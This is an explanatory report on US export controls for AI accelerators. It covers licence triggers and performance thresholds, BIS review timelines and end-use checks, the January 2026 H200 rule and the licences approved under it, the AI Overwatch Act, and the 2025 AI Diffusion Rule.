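# Licensing and inspecting general-purpose AI chips: delays, compliance costs and enforcement

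## How an export licence for an AI chip works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer abroad for a stated use. The United States requires one for many foreign sales of advanced AI chips, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides whether to grant these licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules for goods with both kinds of use. US officials can visit buyers before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive.

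Governments, chip makers and researchers disagree about how far export controls on AI chips should go. Some want officials to review every sale of a powerful chip in advance, while others think broad licensing stifles legitimate trade. Some would let most sales proceed and then monitor the chips and customers, and others would control only military items and military uses. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a powerful chip, which sales need permission, and how long officials may take.

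### One chip, many users

General-purpose accelerators are chips for the parallel arithmetic of AI and scientific computing, sold to all kinds of buyers. Nvidia's H100 and H200, for example, are graphics processing units (GPUs). The US export rules also cover tensor processing units, programmable logic chips and chips custom-built for one application.

An AI accelerator multiplies two numbers and adds a third, in thousands of circuits at once. A neural network relies on this operation whether it looks for tumours in a scan, answers customers' questions or picks out a vehicle in drone footage, so a hospital, a cloud company and an air force can all buy the same chip. The cloud company complicates matters further because it rents its chips by the hour to customers the seller never meets.

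In the rule that set the present chip thresholds, BIS (2023) listed military uses that concern it, including unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons, cyber attacks, and AI models that speed up military planning and logistics. The same hardware also has civilian uses, so an official reviewing an application for accelerators can't infer the use from the product, as they could with missile parts. They have to ask where the accelerators are going, who is buying them and what the buyer plans to do with them.

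### How the rules measure a chip

The rules still need a number to separate the chips that matter from ordinary electronics. That number is total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Bit length is how many binary digits each number has, and longer numbers are more precise and take more circuitry to multiply. BIS writes the formula this way:

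TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the speed on a data sheet usually already includes this factor. For a chip with several processing units, BIS adds up their scores.

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the standard server version of the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only the speed without skipping, which is half that, about 989 trillion. The score is then 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that handles several bit lengths can have several scores, and BIS uses the highest. The H100 performs only about 34 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, the precision that much scientific simulation needs. Its 64-bit score is therefore near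 2,200, but this does not lower its rating.

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than three times over. BIS added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could stay under 4,800 by buying a larger number of smaller chips and linking them. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 still falls in the top control category if its density is at least 5.92, which at that TPP means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A second category covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, are not controlled unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

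TPP is a crude measure because it counts only peak arithmetic and leaves out how fast data reaches the arithmetic circuits, which often limits real AI work. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, although its memory is considerably larger and faster. BIS has since used a limit on memory speed alongside TPP in its policy on sales to China.

### Three questions about every sale

A seller with a foreign customer has to work out whether the sale needs a licence, whether a standing exception removes that need, and, if no exception applies, what starting position officials will take when they review the application.

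An export can need a licence because of the item, its destination, the buyer's ownership or the intended use. A seller who is unsure how a chip is classified can ask BIS, and *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers applications, gives the agency 14 days to answer. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Thailand can therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States.

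Exporting top-category chips now requires a licence for about 45 destination countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a summary for lawyers. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe are outside that group. The strictest rules apply to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries. It has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Macau is not on the list but is treated in much the same way.

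Because a company can buy through a subsidiary, a sale needs a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS interprets this requirement as covering cases where such a company is the real purchaser behind someone else's order, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties, and most sales to them need a licence, whatever country they are in.

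The remaining trigger is who will use the chip, or for what. A military user or purpose can create a licence requirement where the destination alone would not. Since November 2026, a data centre can also create one if it gives D:5 or Macau companies access to more than 12 million TPP, roughly the combined performance of 750 H100s.

Sales inside the United States need no licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the agency's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, to regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An American company can buy ten thousand H200s for a data centre in Texas without asking BIS, and may need a licence only if the chips are to go abroad. Some people have proposed licensing or tracking domestic sales, but no such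 rule is in force.

A licence exception lets a sale go ahead without an application if it meets set conditions. The 2023 rule created one for chips, Notified Advanced Computing. It covers the weaker category of data-centre chips, and also powerful chips that their makers do not sell for data centres. The seller needs a written purchase order, and the buyer and the use must not be military. For a D:5 country or Macau, the seller must also notify BIS before the first shipment, and BIS then has 25 days to consult other departments and object. In April 2024 BIS created a separate exception for sales that need no notice, according to its bulletin for shippers, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*. An H200 qualifies for neither exception, since it is a data-centre chip with a performance score far above 4,800.

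If no exception fits, the seller applies for a licence, and the review policy affects how likely BIS is to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless there is a specific reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses it unless there is a specific reason to grant it, and many firms do not bother to apply. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. The table shows how these rules applied to an H200 in early December 2026, assuming that the buyer was not on the Entity List and had no military purpose.

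| Buyer of an H200 | Licence needed? | Why | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital in Ohio | No | Domestic sale | None |
| German hospital | No | No trigger applies | None |
| Cloud company in the United Arab Emirates without US pre-approval | Yes | Destination | Presumption of approval |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Parent company | Presumption of denial |
| Cloud company in Shanghai, with chips shipped from the US | Yes | Destination and parent company | Case by case, if the exporter meets set conditions |
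| German cloud company that rents a minor share of its chips, but over 12 million TPP, to Chinese firms | Yes | Use | Case by case |

In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Frankfurt.

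### The 90-day clock

Suppose a server maker in California applies to BIS for a licence to ship 500 H200s to the cloud company in Shanghai. Part 750 gives the government 90 calendar days to decide the case or refer it to the President. The time limits date from a 1995 executive order that Congress later wrote into the 2018 act, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

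The count of days begins when BIS registers the application in its electronic system, which may be later than the day the company sends it. If gaps in the form prevent registration and BIS cannot reach the applicant, BIS returns the form and the count never starts. If BIS registers the application but cannot get a crucial defect corrected, it returns the application without action. If the company resubmits, the count starts over.

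BIS has until day 9 to complete its first review. Its staff check the classification of the chips, ask for missing documents, and consider the stated use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. They can approve the application, announce that they intend to deny it, or return it if the sale needs no licence. Otherwise they refer it to the other departments with a right to review it, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. Defense and State both consider "regional stability", the legal ground for the chip controls, while Energy looks mainly for nuclear risks.

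Each department has 30 days from the referral, until day 39, to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If it misses the deadline or omits the reasons or citations, BIS treats it as having no objection. If BIS misses the 90-day deadline, however, the applicant does not automatically receive a licence under this timetable.

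When the departments disagree, the case climbs through three interagency bodies:

1. The chair of the Operating Committee decides within 14 days, by day 53, and may hear the applicant in person first. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal, until day 58.
2. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy decides by majority vote within 11 days, by day 69. Dissenters again have 5 days, until day 74.
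3. The Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, votes within 11 days, by day 85. A dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to the President, which brings the total to 90.

A department that disagrees with a licensing decision needs a more senior official to back each further appeal. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign the appeal to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal further. Presumably few department heads want to use their influence on a single shipment of servers.

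A review can take much longer than 90 calendar days because several events stop the clock. The most common pauses are probably those in which BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question or respond to proposed conditions. The clock also stops while officials check the buyer abroad, while the State Department seeks a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods, and while BIS consults other governments under an international arrangement. Some sales require notice to Congress, which adds 30 days for sensitive items going to military or police users in Iran, North Korea or Syria. Even apart from these pauses, exporters who answered the CSIS survey in early 2026 commonly reported waits well past the limit.

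If BIS decides against the server maker, it must notify the company within 5 days, explaining the legal basis and any changes that would let BIS reconsider. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells it otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the company then has another 45 days to appeal.

A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application and its supporting letters, and the exporter must tell the buyer about any conditions. A false statement of any importance in the application voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS can revoke a licence without notice. The system therefore relies heavily on what applicants say about overseas customers, and inspections are the government's main direct way of checking it.

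### Checks on the buyer

An end-use check is an official visit to a buyer. A check made before BIS decides on a licence is called a pre-licence check. Under BIS's regulation, it is meant to establish the recipient's identity and reliability and to substantiate the applicant's claims. For the Shanghai sale, an official might confirm that the cloud company exists at the address on the form, has a building with enough power for 500 accelerators, and does the kind of business it describes.

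Pre-licence checks can lengthen the wait for a decision. Officials must request a check within 5 days of deciding that they need it, and must report the resulting analysis within 5 days. The regulation sets no time limit on the visit itself, which may depend on the host government's consent, and the 90-day count pauses in the meantime. If the buyer or its government prevents the visit, BIS takes that into account in its decision.

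In a post-shipment verification, officials visit the place named in the licence after delivery to check that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as it promised. They are looking for diversion, the passing of a controlled item to a buyer, place or use that BIS has not authorised. The check does not affect how long licensing takes, and the exporter has already been paid by then, so the sanction is mostly against future sales. BIS made that threat more explicit in October 2022, when it warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments block end-use checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

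Each visit provides evidence only about the day it takes place. A buyer can pass a pre-licence check honestly and resell the chips a year later. A chip can also stay at its licensed location while a customer in another country uses it over a network.

### The main dates

BIS imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and rewrote them around TPP in October 2023. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing, but in May 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the rule (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. In November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) extended licensing to chips for data centres that sell large amounts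 of computing power to Chinese companies.

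## The case for government review before each sale

BIS has the most leverage before a chip ships, because the seller wants the money and the buyer wants the chip. It can demand documents, reduce the order, attach conditions or refuse the sale. After delivery, it can refuse the buyer's next order and prosecute anyone within reach who lied to it, but it can't recall a chip from a data centre in Shanghai, where the chip may go on working for years. This loss of leverage is the main reason to review sales in advance.

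Government review before each sale matters only if the wrong buyer could do serious harm with the chip. Rep. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thinks such a buyer could. He called advanced AI chips "the cutting edge of warfare" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). His ally Rep. Keith Self argued that chips that train leading AI models "can just as easily power military targeting", mass surveillance and cyber operations, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025).

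Two senior Democrats, Rep. Gregory Meeks and Sen. Elizabeth Warren, made a legal argument to the same effect in December 2025, writing to BIS that the Export Control Reform Act commits the country to restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's "military potential". They added that the Justice Department had recently described chips like the H200 as "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*.

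A civilian buyer can still serve a military. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) singles out countries that pursue "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, and countries whose laws oblige companies to assist security agencies. A cloud company in such a country may sincerely promise civilian use but not be free to keep that promise. The amendment, which Mast offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026, would require BIS to explain how the conditions of each licence address this problem.

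Some supporters of review worry more about China's total computing power than about particular buyers. In January 2026 a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told Mast's committee that China already had brilliant engineers, plenty of data and subsidised electricity, while America's advantage was access to the most powerful chips (FDD, 2026). At a hearing that month Mast said that if Nvidia sold freely to China, the Chinese Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Rep. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House intelligence committee, said "we must starve China of the compute they need to compete".

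Worries about military users and worries about China's total computing power call for different policies. If the danger is military users, officials should investigate each buyer and approve the harmless ones. Mast seemed to have this in mind in February, when he said "we want to get to the point of no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). But if the danger is total computing power, a chip sold to a Chinese hospital matters too, because it frees another chip for someone else. Screening buyers does little to prevent that, so the remedy is a limit on numbers or a ban. BIS's January 2026 rule has elements of both approaches.

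### What the January 2026 rule asks of a seller

A California server maker that wants to ship 500 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai has to show that the chip falls below two limits to get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The limits are a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just passes, with a TPP of about 20,900, calculated from AMD's published speeds, and a bandwidth of 6,000. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, is far above the TPP limit.

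The limits therefore closely match chips that were already on the market. BIS also intended to cover only products that American customers could buy when it published the rule. The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.

The next condition limits the total TPP of a product that goes to China and Macau to 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counting from its launch to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so for a single product the cap is effectively a limit on the number of chips. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive 500,000 in all. The allowance grows with American sales, and a chip made only for China would have no allowance because it would have no American sales.

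The server maker must also certify that the export won't delay any order from an American customer, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips, and that the sale won't divert foundry capacity from American buyers. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and few of them can make the most advanced ones. BIS can compare the claim about delays with order books and delivery dates. The foundry claim is harder to test because it depends on what a factory would have made otherwise.

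The supply conditions protect American customers and have little to do with military use. They resemble those in an earlier Senate proposal, the GAIN AI Act. Its sponsor, Sen. Jim Banks, wanted American companies to have priority in buying advanced chips. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the January rule adopted the GAIN AI Act's core principles.

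The remaining certifications are about the buyer. The server maker must confirm that:

- the chips are not for a military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use or user;
- no party on the Entity List takes part in the sale, and no such party or military user will get remote access;
- the Shanghai company has know-your-customer checks, which the application must describe, along with the company's physical security.

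If the Shanghai company rents out computing power, the application must also list any intended remote customers that are located in, or have a parent company from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, this could mean listing nearly all its customers. The server maker must also verify that the cloud company won't pass on "model weights" trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on other hardware. The rule is therefore meant to control some of what the chips produce as well as the chips themselves.

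If the server maker leaves out these certifications and does not commit to supplying them before export, the presumption of denial returns. BIS promises to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Yet most of the information about the buyer comes from the buyer and reaches BIS through the seller, and both companies want the sale to go through.

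### What the testing laboratory checks

An independent laboratory must review every shipment of chips before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must do the testing on American soil, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to Shanghai. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country may control it. It can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the transaction, or gain anything from the export beyond its fee.

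The laboratory confirms that the chip's performance is no higher than the application stated. It measures TPP, memory bandwidth, in-package memory capacity, and interconnect bandwidth (how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips). The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

Every shipment is reviewed, but the laboratory may test only a representative sample of chips from each batch. The laboratory chooses the sample, which stops the exporter from setting aside a few compliant chips for inspection. The rule does not specify a sample size, which matters if only a few chips in a batch are non-compliant. If 1% of a large batch were more powerful than the licence allowed, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 40% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. If the whole batch were too powerful, testing one chip would be enough to detect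 it.

The exporter picks the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to keep its client happy. BIS can counter this by revoking a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, through a letter to an exporter or a notice on its website. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS they have chosen another qualified one. A laboratory known for leniency could therefore lose all of this business at once.

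The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), says the testing is meant to verify a chip's "performance and security". The regulation names only measurements of performance. The laboratory could catch a seller that shipped a stronger chip than it had described, but it cannot tell whether the Shanghai company is a front, whom it rents to, or where the chips will be in a year. For those questions the government depends on the certifications, what its own agencies know, and visits to the buyer.

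### The H200 licences

The rule grew out of President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China and would collect a 25% fee. He argued that the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the policy in January, saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, reviewing each sale beforehand allows the chips to be sold safely.

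Members of Congress from both parties objected at once. Warren and Meeks asked the Commerce Department to disclose every H200 application from Chinese companies and to brief the two lawmakers on the chips' military potential before approving any. Moolenaar (2025), the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that China might get "potentially millions of chips that are generations beyond its domestic capabilities" and asked for the evidence behind the decision.

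Nvidia told Chinese customers in December that it aimed to ship by mid-February, starting with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock. By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy the chip but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Kessler told Mast's committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

On 19 November 2026 the committee published the licensing records. The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps such records confidential, but Mast released them under a provision of the same law that allows disclosure when secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Between December and May, Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to China. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, in 21 applications averaging roughly 42,000 chips each, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed*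 (2026).

The records can support quite different conclusions. BIS evidently did not approve all the chips requested, but some of the other 2.5 million may have been in applications still pending in May, when the records end. The volume cap would have been an obstacle to the full amount anyway, because to ship 3.4 million chips to China, the two companies would have needed to deliver at least 6.8 million of the same chips to American customers.

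BIS cleared 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

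The Pentagon's list of military companies is separate from the Entity List, and being on it does not by itself bar a company from getting a licence. The January rule uses the EAR's own definition of a military user, which depends on what the buyer does and supports. Officials can therefore decide that Tencent's cloud business is a civilian user while the Pentagon classes Tencent as a military company. People who share Mast's view see that as a failure of review. The Pentagon's list can also be seen as the cruder test, because it labels a whole company while BIS judges a particular sale. Which test is better depends largely on whether a Chinese company can keep its civilian and military work apart, and critics of the sales doubt that it can.

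Nvidia's applications named three companies as possible installers of the systems in Chinese data centres. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* reports that *New York Times* reporters visited the offices of two of them, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies. The offices were empty, and nobody there had heard of the firms. Mast called both "fake companies" and fronts for smuggling, although he spoke conditionally about whether BIS had approved sales through them. The third company, Aivres Systems, was a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese firm. Yet every application from Nvidia and AMD stated that the risk of diversion was low.

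The reporters found the office empty in the autumn by going to the address, which is what a pre-licence check is supposed to do. The company may still have been genuine when BIS considered the applications in the spring. The episode supports the case for review before each sale, but it also shows that a review achieves little when officials rely on what is in the file.

Nvidia's spokesman said that licensing had taken more than half a year, that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", and that all the company's shipments were legal and authorised by the government. The Commerce Department replied that it based its licensing on the January rule, which had added significant national security requirements, and that it followed the regulations closely. AMD said that it complied with American export law. By then Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, and it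 has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It is unclear how many of the 879,868 chips ever arrived.

Officials also reportedly came under pressure, though the evidence for this is thinner. According to Freedom Bunker, a website that reposts other outlets' articles, Nvidia's general counsel spoke in January to more than a dozen officials who were writing the terms for H200 exports. He reportedly mentioned a meeting with Trump and told them, "He wants this to go fast." If the account is right, a company with a great deal to gain pressed officials while they were writing the rule, before most of the licensing decisions. The account is weak evidence about how officials handled any one application.

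Disagreement inside the administration is easier to document. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not yet put Megaspeed on the Entity List. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since 2024 over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bessent also asked whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the list. Megaspeed says that it complies with American export controls. The records that Mast released include Nvidia's April application, made during the investigation, to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed.

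Eastland reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council also directed Commerce to issue the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. So officials who wanted stricter controls got some of them by going above the licensing agency. This weakens the case for relying only on that agency's judgement, and Mast would address the problem by giving Congress a part in the system.

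### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's decision. He modeled it on the law under which Congress has reviewed major arms sales since 1976. Under the bill, BIS would still review applications, but it would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving an export of advanced AI chips to China or another listed country. Congress could block the sale within that time by passing a joint resolution in both chambers.

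A President who wanted the H200 sales to go ahead could usually protect them, because he can veto a joint resolution blocking them, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The bill would probably have more effect by forcing disclosure. Congress learned who had received H200 licences about six months after the approvals, when Mast released the records. With a 30-day notice, its committees would have known before each licence took effect.

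Mast's June 2026 text would require BIS to send the committees a notice containing the application and the proposed licence, with the number of chips, the final user and all the conditions. BIS would also have to certify that enforceable safeguards ensured that the user "has not, does not, and will not" support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern. The certification would include a statement that the government has no information to the contrary. An official would probably struggle to sign that for Tencent or Alibaba while the Pentagon lists them as military companies, so the requirement might work as a ban for the largest Chinese buyers.

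Other certifications would cover American chip supplies, including memory, and America's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. The certification on computing power addresses the worry about China's total capacity, which a buyer-by-buyer review leaves out. The waiting period would be 60 days instead of 30 for notices arriving between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress usually takes its summer break.

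For stronger chips, the June text would have required BIS to refuse licences without review. This ban would have covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The H200's performance density, about 19, is just under that limit. The density limit would have stopped manufacturers from selling cut-down versions of newer, denser designs. The ban would also have covered data-centre chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and had a TPP of 4,800 or more, with lower limits for denser chips. In effect, China's legal purchases would have stayed at the level of chips on sale by the end of 2025. The text would also have cancelled existing licences and blocked new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for AI competition with China.

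Mast's committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January, according to Roll Call (2026). Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that this version included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. Most of the opposition came from outside the committee. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that accused the bill of limiting Trump's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that it would give Congress a veto, and that a Democratic House could use it to approve sales to China or to delay Trump's restrictions, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). She was wrong about approving sales, because a resolution could only prohibit a sale that BIS was ready to approve. Mast dismissed the criticism as "NVIDIA's lobbying talking points".

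Chip makers object that overly broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and cause American firms to lose the Chinese market. After the Senate added a version of the Act to its defence bill in July 2026, Nvidia and AMD pressed the administration to get the provisions removed or changed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

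Supporters of chip controls turned to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. The House passed its version without comparable chip controls, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In the Senate, Banks and Warren had introduced their own AI Overwatch Act on 30 April. It included the 30-day notice, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill. A different version went into the Senate's defence bill in July.

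Banks's summary of that version describes a milder law than Mast's June text. The bill would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months. For less advanced ones, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that an export met conditions much like those of the January rule, covering American supply, foundry capacity, military use and remote access. Each sale would need its own licence. The summary mentions no 30-day wait and no power to block a sale.

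Eastland reported that Sen. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the Act in the final defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The final version would keep Blackwell-class chips from China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and neither chamber had voted on it. If the final version follows the Senate's July version, it will turn much of the January rule into law but leave the decision on each H200 licence with BIS.

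## The case that broad licensing chokes legitimate trade

Chip makers complain most about licensing rules that reach buyers outside China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members account for 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, commented in October 2025 on a separate rule about subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. In that filing, *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025), it accepted that export controls are necessary to keep adversaries from using American technology for military ends, but wanted them targeted and carefully calibrated. It warned that other governments might copy the controls and use them against American firms.

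Opponents of broad licensing argue that most orders come from universities, banks, hospitals and cloud companies, few of which would pass chips to a foreign army. A licence requirement for everyone would therefore mostly delay sales that officials would approve anyway. These delays matter because Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips roughly every year, so a buyer who waits 90 days for permission loses about a quarter of the time in which the chip is the newest on sale.

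Uncertainty about licensing can prevent sales before anyone applies. A cloud company has to lease a building and contract for electricity before its chips arrive. If permission might take one month or ten, the building may stand empty, and the company may buy something else or not build at all. Licensing records don't count these lost sales as refusals, so critics can argue that approval rates understate the harm to trade, but they have trouble showing how many sales were lost this way.

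### Ninety-nine harmless orders for each risky one

Suppose foreign buyers place 1,000 orders for accelerators, and 10 of those orders would end up with a military user or a smuggler. If officials review every order, they delay 99 harmless orders for each risky one.

That ratio alone doesn't settle whether the review is worthwhile, because one diverted order may do far more harm than one delayed order. Let r be the share of orders that are risky, q the share of risky orders that a review stops, H the harm from one risky order that goes through, and D the cost of delaying one harmless order. Leaving aside what the officials themselves cost, the review pays for itself when:

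r × q × H > (1 − r) × D

If r is 1% and officials stop half of the risky orders, H has to be more than 198 times D. A delay that costs $1 million per order would be justified only if a diverted order did more than $198 million of harm. Someone worried about China's armed forces might readily accept that figure for an order of 40,000 H200s, but probably not for an order of eight.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the cost D depends on how long officials take, so reviewing every order would cost little if they cleared the harmless ones in two days. The example therefore counts against slow review at least as much as against broad review. Second, the share of risky orders, r, isn't fixed. Some smugglers presumably don't apply because they expect officials to check their orders, and r would rise if the reviews stopped. A low rate of bad applications could mean either that the buyers are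 harmless or that review deters the others.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the widest licensing regime yet attempted for AI chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export top-category chips to any country. It also required one for the weights of the most powerful unpublished AI models. The rule's exceptions and caps depended on where the buyer was based.

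Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS kept the presumption of denial for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included close American partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). Buyers in the middle group had several ways to get chips, with limits that BIS set in TPP. The table converts these limits into H100s.

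| Route for the middle group | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, about 1,700 H100s |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country through 2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| Ordinary licence, after security assurances from the buyer's government | Up to twice as much, about 100,000 H100s |
| Approved national data-centre operator | About 40,000 H100s per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
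| Approved universal operator, from the United States or an allied country | At most 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-group country and 25% in all of them |

The small-order exception was simpler than a licence, but it had conditions. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. The buyer had to certify that it was still under its yearly limit, and the seller had to tell BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more. Sellers could not use the exception for sales through distributors, so a hospital that bought servers from a local dealer would not have qualified.

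For larger orders, officials would presume approval until the country reached its cap, and after that they would refuse. The applicant had to attach a purchase order, so the buyer had to commit, at least conditionally, before it knew the decision. That decision could depend on how many chips other companies in the same country had already ordered. BIS tried to reduce this uncertainty by posting a public tally of each country's remaining allowance with its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

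Approved data-centre operators did not need a licence for each order, and their chips did not count towards the country cap. In return they had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding American government standard for cloud security, and accept rules on staff and suppliers. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have used this route to put up to 250,000 of them in the middle group of countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. It would also have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

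### The argument over the rule

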